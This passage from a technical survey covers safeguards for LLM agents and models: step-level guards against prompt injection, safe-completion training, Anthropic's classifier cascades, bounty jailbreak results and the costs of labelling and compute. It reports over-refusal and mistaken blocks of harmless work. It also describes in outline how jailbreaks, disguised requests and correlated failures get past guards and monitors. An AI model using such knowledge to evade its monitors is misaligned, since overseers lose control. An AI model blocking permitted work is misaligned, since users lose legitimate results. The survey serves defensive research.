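| SFT | 30.7% | 8.9% | 21.8 | 79.7% |
| SFT, then ordinary GRPO | 24.7% | 11.7% | 13.0 | 81.5% |
| SFT, then GRPO with fixed weights | 14.6% | 22.5% | 7.9 | 81.8% |
| SFT, then Balance-GRPO | 21.6% | 13.6% | 8.0 | 82.2% |

Ordinary GRPO closed most of the gap. Balance-GRPO narrowed it from 13.0 to 8.0 points but raised overall accuracy by only 0.7 points, so it mainly replaced some mistaken blocks with misses. Fixed weights replaced more of them, leaving a gap of almost the same size in the opposite direction.

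The trade-off looked much better when the agents were running. Compared with ordinary GRPO, Balance-GRPO raised the share of tasks completed by 5.4 percentage points on AgentDojo and 6.7 on AgentDyn, while the miss rate rose by 0.3 points on each.

### Results in running agents

AgentDyn is another simulated environment. Its tasks are longer and include some helpful instructions from third parties, so a guard can't treat every instruction in a tool's reply as an attack. AgentHarm tests agents on both openly malicious and harmless requests. Its harm score measures how far the agent gets with the malicious tasks, so it isn't a miss rate. All the rows below use the same agent, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

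| Guard | AgentDojo: misses | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDyn: misses | AgentDyn: tasks completed | AgentHarm: harm score | AgentHarm: harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.1% | 89.7% | 21.2% | 73.3% | 22.8 | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, without guard training | 12.3% | 93.0% | 15.7% | 70.0% | 14.0 | 67.3% |
| TS-Guard | 6.2% | 92.8% | 13.8% | 70.0% | 5.4 | 58.4% |
| StepGuard | 1.2% | 90.7% | 9.3% | 66.7% | 3.4 | 52.8% |

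Across AgentDojo and AgentDyn, StepGuard cut the mean miss rate by 77.3%, from about 23% to 5%, and mean task completion fell by 2.8 points. These averages combine two different outcomes. On AgentDojo, StepGuard removed about 95% of the misses and the agent completed slightly more tasks. On AgentDyn, it removed 56% and the agent completed 6.6 points fewer. (The AgentDyn completion rates are all multiples of 1/60, which suggests a set of 60 tasks and a loss of about four.)

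The trade-off was worst on AgentHarm, where the harm score fell from 22.8 to 3.4 but the agent also failed many harmless tasks it would otherwise have completed.

Zheng and colleagues also tested Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist injected instructions without a separate guard. Its miss rates of 1.9% and 9.0% were close to StepGuard's, but it completed only 84.5% of AgentDojo tasks and 55.0% of AgentDyn tasks. This is weak evidence that using a guard is better than training the agent, because a different underlying model could explain the difference in completion.

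### The errors that remain

Zheng and colleagues examined all 575 of StepGuard's mistakes on their labelled tests and assigned each one a main cause. The percentages below are shares of each kind of error, not of all cases.

| Safe cases wrongly flagged (307) | Share | Unsafe cases missed (268) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless use of a sensitive tool | 43.6% | Malicious intent | 19.8% |
| Suspicious content that the agent handled safely | 25.7% | Misunderstood or malicious tool | 17.5% |
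| Poor workflow mistaken for danger | 20.8% | Breach of authorisation or privacy | 17.5% |
| Authorised external action | 3.3% | Risk spread over several steps | 17.5% |
| Broad but authorised scope | 1.6% | Injection that depends on context | 16.4% |
| Other | 4.9% | Harmful content, or other | 11.2% |

The two largest causes of mistaken flags are the guard's reliance on tool names and on suspicious histories. StepGen's data should discourage both shortcuts, but it only reduced them.

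Some misses reflect what StepGuard was trained to detect. In one case, a user asked an agent to find code and submit it as coursework under a named student's identity. StepGuard found no injection, data leak or damage to a system, so it passed the run. Indirect injections make up 63% of StepGen's pool, while malicious requests and jailbreaks make up only 2%. Adding 1,000 examples of openly harmful requests to the reinforcement learning data raised accuracy on the test of malicious requests by 8.3 points and barely lowered it on the AgentDojo cases.

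Adding more examples of bad calls helps less when the risk is spread over several steps. An agent might copy a customer list into a report, save the report in a shared folder and later make the folder public. Each call could look routine on its own, so the guard has to connect them. *LEANGUARD* handles such dependencies with explicit rules about the state of the system, but someone has to write them. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) trains the agent itself with a judge that compares whole runs, so the training can favour refusing early over abandoning a harmful task halfway through.

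StepGuard and TS-Guard closely resemble process reward models, but they give a safety verdict on each step rather than a score for progress. They should pass a pointless search that does no harm and flag an efficient call that leaks data. About a fifth of StepGuard's mistaken flags occurred because it treated inefficient planning or irrelevant material as a safety violation.

### TS-Guard tells the agent why

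Mou and colleagues released TS-Guard in January 2026, about seven months before StepGuard. It predicts three things about each call: whether the user's request is malicious, whether the call is linked to a third-party attack, and whether the call is safe (0), potentially unsafe (0.5) or clearly unsafe (1). For call 4 in the email task, the correct predictions are no, yes and 1. The reward is 1 minus 1/3 for each wrong prediction.

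TS-Guard has 7 billion parameters and was trained on about 2,200 labelled steps with GRPO alone. Mou and colleagues found that GRPO alone generalised better than SFT or SFT followed by reinforcement learning. The two guards used different data and starting models, so this result doesn't show that StepGuard's SFT stage was a mistake.

StepGuard and TS-Guard differ most clearly in what the agent receives after a block. StepGuard's agent gets a message to reconsider, without the guard's reasons. With TS-Guard, a framework called TS-Flow gives the agent the guard's full analysis and a suggestion to try a safer call. In the email task, the agent would learn from this analysis that the user's request was fine and that the problem came from the supplier's email.

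Mou and colleagues tested the value of the explanation with a Qwen2.5-14B agent facing indirect injections:

| Feedback to the agent | Miss rate | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 86.5% | 52.3% |
| Safety rating only | 26.0% | 52.5% |
| Full analysis | 7.0% | 58.1% |

The same guard did much better when it gave the agent a reason for blocking a call. One likely reason is that an agent without an explanation retries the injected task. If a guard has an independent 10% chance of missing each harmful call, an attacker has a 27% chance of getting at least one of three attempts through.

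A guard can also stop the whole task. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) describes one that ends the run at the first block and also blocks whenever its checker fails or times out. Ending the run prevents further attempts, but it lets one injected line deny the user a legitimate result. With GPT-4o as the agent on AgentDojo, a system that stopped on detection had a miss rate of 1.0% and completed 20.8% of tasks. TS-Flow had a miss rate of 1.2% and completed 42.8%. The unguarded agent completed 26.9%, as it often pursued the attacker's task instead of the user's. The stopping system used an additional input filter, so stopping may not explain the whole difference.

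Feedback can help with ordinary mistakes too. In *Guardian Agent Bench*, Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026) used rule-based checks that pass a call, block it or return instructions for correcting it. The checks target errors such as missing parameters more than policy violations. They recovered 19.9% of failed runs, with a false-positive rate of 0.5%. Most of the researchers work for Vectara, which sells one of the agent platforms they tested.

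In Zheng and colleagues' tests, every guard used the same request to reconsider, so TS-Guard ran without the explanations that had helped it most. StepGuard had lower miss rates, but TS-Guard's agent completed more tasks in all three environments. On single calls, StepGuard was more accurate on AgentDojo cases (95.7% versus 91.7%) and slightly less accurate on malicious requests (73.8% versus 76.2%).

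### Accurate verdicts, unsafe runs

Most of these tests involve an attacker or a malicious user. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) studies harmless requests that an agent can carry out in a harmful way. For example, a user asks the agent to clear their YouTube history, and the quickest method also deletes the history of other sites.

The best guard they tested, a prompted Gemini 3 Pro Preview, labelled 324 individual actions as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe, and was correct on 79.9% of them. They did not test StepGuard or TS-Guard. They also ran a Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent on 45 tasks with and without the Gemini guard, which explained its blocks and allowed two retries. The agent finished 17 tasks unsafely without the guard and 15 with it. The guard turned one unsafe run into a safe one and stopped another unsafe run, but it also stopped a run that had been safe without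 it.

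## Output limits in production: OpenAI's safe-completions and Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a method for limiting what their commercial models produce. OpenAI's safe-completions method trains the generator to answer as much of a request as the policy allows. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers method leaves the generator unchanged and uses separate classifiers to screen for violations. Nearly all the published results come from each company's evaluation of its own system.

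### Judging the answer instead of the request

OpenAI trained earlier models, including o3, to decide whether a request was acceptable and then either comply or refuse. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show how this can go wrong. They gave o3 two requests for the same technical details about igniting fireworks from a distance. The model fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise but refused the one that sounded slightly more suspicious, although the information would have been equally dangerous in both cases.

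The problem is worst for dual-use requests, which have both legitimate and harmful uses. If the model can only comply or refuse, the developer has to turn away many students and researchers or risk giving someone usable instructions. In a safe completion, the model instead explains the subject in general terms and leaves out the operational detail.

OpenAI rewrote the illicit behaviour section of its policy to match. The rules used to depend on whether the user wanted advice or instructions for wrongdoing, but now depend on whether the answer would make a harmful act materially easier. The model can now answer a question about how car thieves work with a broad overview of well-known methods. It should still refuse a user who states an intention to cause harm, even if the information is harmless.

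### A reward for help within the policy

Training starts with SFT on examples that a reasoning model writes:

1. OpenAI adds the relevant policy to a prompt and tells the model to consult it.
2. The model reasons about the policy and then answers in full, gives a safe completion, or refuses and suggests alternatives.
3. A second model, which also has the policy, discards examples with unsafe answers.
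4. The generator trains on the original prompt, without the policy, followed by the reasoning and the answer.

Since the policy is missing from the final prompt, the generator has to learn to recall and apply it.

Reinforcement learning follows. Two reward models score each finished answer from 0 to 1, one for safety (*s*) and one for helpfulness (*h*), and the reward is

*r* = *h* × *s*.

The safety score is 1 for an answer that complies with the policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and in between for a borderline one. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as a clear reason for refusing or a safer alternative. Neither reward model scores the chain of thought.

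For the scam message from the earlier examples, the scores might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Answer | *h* | *s* | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing scam message | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Refusal with advice on spotting scams | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Outline of how such scams are worded, slightly too specific | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |

The scam message gets no reward and a bare refusal gets very little, so the generator learns to refuse helpfully. But the last row gets the highest reward, even though it mildly breaks the policy. STAIR's reward ruled this out by ranking every safe answer above every unsafe one. When the scores are multiplied instead, a small violation can raise the reward if it makes the answer much more helpful. How often that happens depends on how harshly the safety model scores borderline answers.

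OpenAI had already used structured safety scores in its rule-based rewards of 2024. Yuan and colleagues describe these as splitting a policy into separate clauses to give the generator more detailed feedback than a single preference score would. Safe-completions adds helpfulness to the same reward, so safety is no longer a separate task.

### How it compared with refusal training

Yuan and colleagues compared two pairs of models. The controlled pair resembled OpenAI's o4-mini and had the same architecture and amount of safety training, but one model learned to refuse and the other learned safe completions. The production pair was o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many other ways. A reasoning model graded the answers to about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, with four answers to each prompt.

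In the controlled pair, safe-completion training reduced violations on dual-use prompts and made little difference on benign and malicious ones. In the production pair, the share of safe answers rose by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. Those larger gains may come as much from GPT-5 being a better model as from the change in safety training.

Helpfulness rose most on malicious prompts, by more than a point on a scale of 1 to 4 in the controlled pair. A bare refusal scores 1, safety education 2 and useful alternatives 3, so more informative refusals score higher. Gains on benign and dual-use prompts were small. Yuan and colleagues averaged helpfulness over safe answers only and did not report a benign refusal rate. They also don't say whether the refusal-trained model in the controlled pair learned the old policy or the new one. If it learned the old one, some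 of the difference came from the looser rules.

The remaining failures were also less severe. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, the grader rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. GPT-5 Thinking also gave fewer unsafe answers overall, so it gave fewer moderately or highly harmful answers in total, as well as a smaller share. The controlled models were about equally safe on these prompts, and the safe-completion model was about half a point more helpful.

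A model that learned from automatic graders may do well with another automatic grader for the wrong reasons, so the human ratings are useful. Reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour:

| Pair | Training | Answers rated safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled | Refusal | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled | Safe-completions | 90% | 53% |
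| Production | Refusal (o3) | 85% | 32% |
| Production | Safe-completions (GPT-5 Thinking) | 90% | 56% |

The helpfulness figures don't add up to 100% because reviewers could choose a tie. The controlled result is good evidence that the method makes answers more helpful without making them less safe. It is weaker evidence of how the models respond to determined attackers, since the prompts came from ordinary traffic rather than from people trying to defeat these models.

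### From a written constitution to training data

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, start from a constitution, which lists in ordinary language what a guard should block and what it should allow. For chemical weapons, the blocked list includes acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, while the allowed list includes school chemistry and the properties of household products. Anthropic turns these lists into training data as follows:

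1. A model without safety training writes requests that cover the categories, along with harmful and harmless answers.
2. Another model removes any accidental refusals.
3. Software translates, paraphrases and disguises the examples, and a language model generates new attacks.
4. The developers add ordinary harmless conversations to reduce mistaken blocks.

Each training example has one label, harmful or harmless, for the whole text, so the classifiers need no preference pairs or step labels. When the policy changes, Anthropic can edit the constitution, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers without retraining the generator.

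### Stopping an answer as it appears

The first version used one classifier to check the prompt and another to check the answer as the generator wrote it. After each token, the second classifier estimated the probability that the full answer would be harmful, and the system stopped the answer if that estimate passed a threshold. Unlike SAFFRON-1's search, this classifier did not choose what the generator wrote next.

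The loss for the output classifier is

loss = λ · (next-token loss) + Σₜ cross-entropy(*y*, *pₜ*),

where *y* is the label for the whole answer and *pₜ* is the estimate after token *t*. The next-token term keeps the classifier close to an ordinary language model, which helps prevent overfitting.

Stopping an answer is final. If the estimates run 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 and the threshold is 0.5, the answer ends at the second token despite the later drop. To reflect this, *pₜ* gradually changes during training from the current estimate to the highest estimate so far. Using the highest estimate from the start could make training unstable, because only one token in each answer would determine the update.

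Anthropic tested a prototype by offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all the harmful questions in a field. It invited 405 people, and about 183 actively participated, spending an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours. The ten target questions concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of the 113 reports contained a jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

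The prototype also refused 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, which made it too strict to deploy. Sharma and colleagues then built a version for chemical weapons that added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate and 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. It blocked over 95% of a set of machine-generated attacks, while the model's own safety training blocked 14%. But the strongest evidence of robustness came from human attacks on the prototype, and the human attackers had not targeted this later version.

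The test also exposed a fault in the surrounding software, which let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

### The 2026 version: a cheap check, then a stronger one

Further testing found attacks that exploited the classifiers' separate judgments of the prompt and the answer, since an answer can look harmless without its prompt. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. The new classifier used 50% more compute than the pair, so they looked for a way to avoid running it on every exchange.

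Their production design has two stages:

- A linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the generator's internal activations, watches every exchange at almost no cost.
- If the probe's score passes a threshold, a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange. The final score is 55% probe and 45% classifier.

The probe can be oversensitive because it only escalates exchanges and doesn't refuse them. In a month of testing on real traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges and the system flagged 0.05%, or roughly one in 110 of those escalated.

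As with SingProbe, training gives more weight to tokens with high probe scores, because each label covers a whole exchange. Cunningham and colleagues also average the scores over 16 tokens during training, which stops a single odd token from triggering a false alarm.

The table gives Anthropic's own measurements. A jailbreak counts as serious if it got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

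| System | Classifier compute (first row = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The production design used about 40 times less compute than the single exchange classifier (150 / 3.5), but its refusal rate was slightly higher. The paper emphasises a fall in the refusal rate from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% comes from the 2025 version, which had a different constitution and thresholds. The fall is from 0.073% to 0.050% when the baseline is the newer measurement of the two separate classifiers. The 0.05% may also include correct blocks, so it can't be treated as a benign refusal rate.

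Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the production design and found no universal jailbreak that answered all eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. The one serious jailbreak they found took 30 hours.

These counts are too small to show that the new design is more robust than the exchange classifier. At the exchange classifier's rate, 198,000 attempts would be expected to turn up 1.75 serious jailbreaks, so finding one is unremarkable. At the rate for the two separate classifiers, the expected number is 3.7, and there would still be about a 12% chance of finding one or none. (Both calculations treat attempts as independent, which they aren't, since attackers build on what worked before.)

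A bounty program can also miss jailbreaks. For the design in the third row, no participant found a jailbreak that answered all eight questions in such detail. Experts working outside the program did find universal jailbreaks, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

### What a second layer adds

A company can use both approaches by training the generator and adding a guard that checks its output. Suppose each misses 10% of harmful requests. A violation gets through only if both miss it, which happens 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time if their failures are independent.

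If both fail on the same requests, the second layer adds nothing and the miss rate stays at 10%. In between, the combined miss rate depends on the correlation ρ between their failures:

combined miss rate = *m*₁*m*₂ + ρ √(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂)).

If two safeguards each miss 10% of cases and their misses have correlation ρ, both miss 1% + 9% × ρ of cases. Even a modest correlation of 0.2 raises that rate to 2.8%, from 1% with independent misses.

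Adding a second layer increases mistaken blocks. If each layer wrongly blocks 1% of benign requests and their errors are independent, together they wrongly block 1.99%, because a request has to pass both. The next table compares this arrangement with one that blocks a request only if both layers flag it.

| | Either layer can block | Both layers must object |
|---|---|---|
| Misses, independent failures | 1% | 19% |
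| Misses, identical failures | 10% | 10% |
| Mistaken blocks, independent errors | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Mistaken blocks, identical errors | 1% | 1% |

A cascade is more like the right-hand column, because a harmful exchange gets through if the first stage doesn't escalate it. The first stage therefore needs a very low miss rate, but many false alarms are acceptable.

The two layers' misses are unlikely to be fully independent. Suppose 90% of harmful requests are plain and both layers catch them all, while the other 10% use a disguise that gets past both. Each layer misses 10% of harmful requests, and so does the combination. An attacker who discovers the disguise will use it every time, and both layers will miss all of that attacker's requests.

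Using different kinds of detector can reduce the overlap. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier also blocked more attacks than combining the two classifiers, although the researchers chose the weights for the combinations using the test data.

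Sharma and colleagues measured the effect of adding layers of defense on a sample of prompts from the 2025 red-teaming. The miss rate was about 16% for a model without safety training and 14% for one with it. Adding the prompt classifier cut the rate to 2%, and adding the answer classifier cut it to 0.5%. The starting rate was low, probably because attackers had reworded their questions so heavily that even an unprotected model often gave nothing useful. The answer classifier still let through a quarter of the attacks that had got past the other layers.

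### What the companies used in September 2026

OpenAI combines both approaches in GPT-6 Astra, which it released on 3 September. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI still judges the model's own behaviour mainly by its safe-completion rate, measured with the run-time checks switched off. For biology, OpenAI trains the model separately from its classifiers so that their failures overlap less.

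The run-time checks resemble Anthropic's cascade. A fast classifier flags biological, chemical or cybersecurity content for a reasoning model, which determines whether to block the answer. In higher-risk uses, classifiers that use Astra's internal activations can pause the text on the user's screen while another check runs. If that check finds nothing harmful, the text resumes, so the false alarm only delays the answer.

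These checks also enforce stricter limits than OpenAI trained into the model. They block some dual-use laboratory help for general users but can allow it for approved research organisations, so the same model can serve both groups. Training can also provide some of this flexibility, since Astra has a more cautious mode that OpenAI can turn on for accounts it considers risky.

A separate monitor reads the agent's reasoning and actions for signs that the agent is exceeding its instructions. The monitor runs alongside the agent, whereas StepGuard holds each tool call until it reaches a verdict. OpenAI therefore warns that the agent can take a harmful action before the monitor intervenes.

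OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the system card, OpenAI built its jailbreak tests from attacks designed to defeat earlier models, which makes the older model look worse. OpenAI also acknowledges in *Path to Astra* that the extra checks will sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work with no obvious link to cybersecurity.

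OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol both at handling unsafe requests and at avoiding unnecessary refusals. That isn't true of the biology results for the model alone:

| Biology test, without run-time checks | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Misses, severe requests | 5.7% | 0.2% |
| Misses, dual-use requests | 8.9% | 3.0% |
| Benign refusals | 1.1% | 2.2% |

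Anthropic relies more visibly on the run-time check. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026), a commentary on their system card, explains that Fable and Mythos are the same model, with classifiers added to Fable. According to its help pages, Anthropic runs classifiers on every request to Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. In Fable 5's June 2026 system card, Anthropic reported that sending blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8 held Fable 5's performance on cybersecurity tests to about the level of Opus 4.8.

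Anthropic also uses the two-stage design in other products. NeuralTrust, a security company, describes the cybersecurity safeguard on Claude Opus 5 as a probe that screens all traffic and sends suspicious conversations to a language-model classifier. The safeguard lets users search source code for vulnerabilities but blocks the same search in compiled programs, a task attackers are more likely to need.

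The system card for Astra includes one outside test of the model together with its safeguards. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, sent requests that it had marked in advance as ones to refuse or ones to answer. The system answered 17.1% of the requests it should have refused, down from 33.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also refused 4.7% of the benign requests, up from 1.0%. SecureBio had noted in its earlier test that such answers vary in risk, so some of them may have done little harm.

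## What each method costs to prepare and to run

Anthropic's two-stage design used about 40 times less classifier compute than a single exchange classifier. Besides run-time compute, blocking outputs requires producing training data, training a model on it, and redoing some of that work when the policy or the generator changes.

### One demonstration, one pair, one answer of twenty steps

| Training item | Text it needs | Judgements it needs | Who or what can supply the label |
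|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | A prompt and one good answer | None beyond a check that the answer follows the policy | A person, or a model prompted with the policy |
| Preference pair | A prompt and two answers | One comparison | A person, a reward model or a language-model judge |
| Twenty-step answer | A prompt and one answer, split into steps | Up to 20 | A person, a language-model judge, or repeated sampling from each step |

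A model can write both answers in a preference pair, so the human work is often just comparing them. When an answer has twenty steps, most of the work is judging it. *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023) estimates that step labels cost four times as much as final-answer labels for a number puzzle whose solutions average four steps. The gap is wider in school mathematics, where a program can check every solution against the problem's one right answer.

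Labels for blocking policy violations can't come from checking answers against a known correct one, because a request has no single safe answer. A person or a model has to judge every finished answer, so labelling each step of a 20-step response costs about 20 times as much as labelling the whole response, if each judgement costs the same.

Annotators often don't need to label every step. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, label a mathematical solution only up to its first wrong step, because it is hard to say what counts as correct after that. The same rule suits a guard that stops an answer at the first unsafe step, but a developer who wants the model to learn to recover also needs labels on the later steps.

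### Refusals in the model's own words

Paying people to write refusals can make the trained model worse. In the *Index SLM Technical Report*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of building safety pairs for DPO on a 1.9-billion-parameter chat model from Bilibili, a Chinese video company. In one, the preferred response was a human-written refusal from a curated collection. In the other, it was a refusal the fine-tuned model generated when a system prompt told it to refuse.

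The human-written refusals inflated the refusal rate and made the model forget things it had learned. The model's own refusals had neither effect. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a model:

perplexity = exp(−log-probability / number of tokens).

The 20-token refusal in the password example had a log-probability of −20, which gives a perplexity of about 2.7. A human-written refusal of the same length with a log-probability of −60 would have a perplexity of about 20. Training the model to produce such unlikely text probably takes larger changes to its parameters, and those changes also affect its other answers.

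They give no refusal rates for either version, so the size of the effect is unknown. The finding also concerns preference pairs for one small model, not SFT, but Jia and colleagues suspected something similar in SFT. They suggested that STAR-1 worked well on a small DeepSeek model because a larger DeepSeek model had written the answers.

Having the model write its own refusals is also cheaper, since it takes a system prompt instead of a human writer. The developer still has to check the refusals, because if the model complies with a prohibited request despite the system prompt, DPO will train it to prefer the violating response.

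### What step labels have cost

Most measured costs of step labels come from mathematics. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), labellers supplied 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions, nearly 11 per solution. Before the main phase, they had to agree with reference labels at least 75% of the time on 30 screening questions, and the researchers mixed further test questions into the work. Removing the quality-control labels and the tasks that labellers couldn't complete left about 800,000 labels.

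*Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) reports paying $572 for 1,200 crowd labels in a text-labelling task unrelated to safety, or about 48 cents each. At that rate, a single comparison would cost 48 cents, a fully labelled twenty-step answer about $9.50, and a set of 1,085,590 labels about half a million dollars. These estimates are rough, because judging steps in one answer may go faster than judging separate texts, but a biologist who can recognise a dangerous protocol will charge more than a crowd worker. The same paper estimates that language models are 100 to 1,000 times more cost-effective as labellers.

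Labelling steps automatically by sampling *T* completions per step takes *T* × *K* completions for an answer with *K* steps (*Athena*, 2025). An answer with 20 steps and ten completions per step therefore needs 200 completions.

Sun, Du and colleagues (2025), in *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model*, reduce this with a binary search for the first wrong step. If completions from the middle of a solution usually succeed, the error must come later, so the search moves to the second half. Twenty steps then need at most five checks. They also choose the starting point and the number of completions according to the difficulty of the problem. These are the costs of labelling the same 800 wrong solutions:

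| Search | Steps checked | Completions | Generated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step in order | 4,204 | 209,810 | 76.7 million |
| Binary search | 2,620 | 133,780 | 42.5 million |
| Binary search adjusted for difficulty | 2,539 | 70,400 | 27.3 million |

The adjusted search checked almost as many steps as the ordinary one, so most of its extra saving came from drawing fewer completions.

Building the full set of 50,000 labelled steps took four A100 GPUs about 260 hours, or roughly 75 seconds of GPU time per step. At $3 per GPU-hour, that is about 6 cents a step, an eighth of the crowd price. But the labels were less useful for locating the first mistake in a solution. A small process reward model trained on them had an F1 score of 35.5 on this task, compared with 41.1 when trained on the human labels from *Let's Verify Step by Step*, a set 16 times larger. With two of three generators,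 the automatic labels were slightly better for picking the best of 128 finished solutions, but blocking at a particular step depends more on locating the error.

Sun and colleagues use known answers to tell which completions succeeded. A developer applying this method to safety without such answers would need a judge to read all the completions. As with STAIR's labels, a step that drafts the scam message would also look safe if most completions ended in a refusal.

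A strong language model can instead read the whole solution and point to the first mistake. Duan and colleagues used about a billion generated tokens to label 563,030 solutions this way, or under 2,000 per solution. They estimate that the labels for two earlier process reward models took more than 17 billion and 4 billion tokens. Their own set took 6% and 20% of those amounts. The search by Sun and colleagues used about 34,000 tokens per wrong solution. The judge was about four times as large as the models that wrote the completions in that search, so the saving in compute is smaller than the saving in tokens, at roughly fivefold.

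Part of the saving came from labelling only the solutions that the process reward model was unsure about. The model had several scoring layers, and a solution went to the judge only if their scores were not confident or disagreed. In a test with 100,000 solutions, this used half the labels and was as accurate as labelling every solution. This selection is risky for a safety guard, because a violation that the guard confidently passes never reaches the judge. Sending the judge a random sample of confident cases as well would catch some of these violations.

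Another option is to start with a small set of human-labelled examples and expand it automatically. Zheng and colleagues' survey of process reward models cites a medical system that began with about 8,000 curated examples. StepGuard's developers avoided much of the labelling by planning the unsafe action before simulating each run, although most of the runs in one batch failed the developers' audit.

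### Training time

The best available comparison of training costs is Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, which ran SFT, DPO and other methods with the same software and the same family of models. It trained and tested them on mathematics, not safety, so its timings are relevant here but its accuracy rankings are not. (The rankings reversed between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters anyway.)

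| Method | GPU-hours, 1.5B model | GPU-hours, 7B model with LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.23 | 5.5 |
| DPO | 0.33 | 6.0 |
| Online reinforcement learning (a form of GRPO) | 2.8 | Not run |

LoRA trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. DPO took about 40% longer than SFT on the smaller model and 9% longer on the larger one. SimPO, a similar method to DPO that also uses pairs of answers but has no reference model, took no longer than SFT on either model. This suggests that DPO's extra time comes from the reference model, not from the second answer in each pair.

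Reinforcement learning used about 12 times as much GPU time as SFT because the model generates new answers throughout training. The ratio was similar for InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, which used 4.9 petaflop/s-days for SFT and 60 for PPO, compared with 3,640 for the original training of GPT-3 (figures cited in Türkoğlu, 2026, *Large Language Models*).

These GPU-hours don't reliably predict what other projects will need. In Li's tests, reinforcement learning took longer on a 0.5B model than on the 1.5B model, so the setup matters as well as the size. The runs were also short. But for a small model trained on human labels, the labels are likely to cost more than the compute. Even a run 100 times as long as the 7B DPO run would cost about $1,800 at $3 per GPU-hour, while 20,000 human comparisons at 48 cents each would cost about $9,500.

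A method can also use step labels only during training, as STAIR does, so that nothing extra runs afterwards. *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports timings for this approach with agents learning household tasks in a text simulation. A language model annotated the steps of failed runs while the agent trained. Generating the agent's actions took about 75% of the time for each training update, so annotation wasn't the bottleneck. Annotation calls per update fell from about 116 to 14 as the agent failed less often. An earlier set of runs took more than twice as long per update because the annotation service was congested.

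### A worked example of run-time compute

A language model needs about 2 floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token it reads or writes. Suppose a generator with 70 billion parameters writes an answer of 1,000 tokens:

2 × 70 billion × 1,000 = 140 TFLOP.

A checker with 8 billion parameters uses 16 TFLOP to read the finished 1,000-token answer once, which adds about 11%. Checking every 50 tokens instead takes 20 checks. The checker still reads each token only once if it uses caching, but without caching it reads 50 tokens, then 100, and so on up to 1,000, for a total of 10,500.

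| Arrangement | Total compute | Compared with the answer alone |
|---|---|---|
| Trained generator, no checker | 140 TFLOP | No change |
| One check of the finished answer | 156 TFLOP | 11% more |
| 20 checks, rereading the text each time | 308 TFLOP | 120% more |
| 20 checks with caching | 156 TFLOP | 11% more |
| Best-of-16 with a critic | 2,496 TFLOP | About 18 times as much |

Checking 20 times need not take more compute than checking once. In best-of-16, nearly all the extra compute goes into writing 15 more answers, so a smaller critic would save little. SAFFRON-1 also uses a lot of compute, since its main test matched the compute of best-of-32.

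These figures leave out the prompt and any text that the checker writes. A 200-token explanation would add 2% if the checker wrote it once, but 46% if it wrote one at each of the 20 checks. Reading a 2,000-token policy in the checker's prompt takes 32 TFLOP, twice as much as reading the answer, unless the system caches the policy across requests.

When a small guard checks an agent's output, it can use more compute than the generator. Suppose the agent has a history of 7,000 tokens and writes a 100-token tool call. A generator with a cache processes only the new tokens, which takes 14 TFLOP. A guard that rereads the whole history along with the tool call uses about 114 TFLOP, eight times as much. If the guard had its own cache, it would use 1.6 TFLOP.

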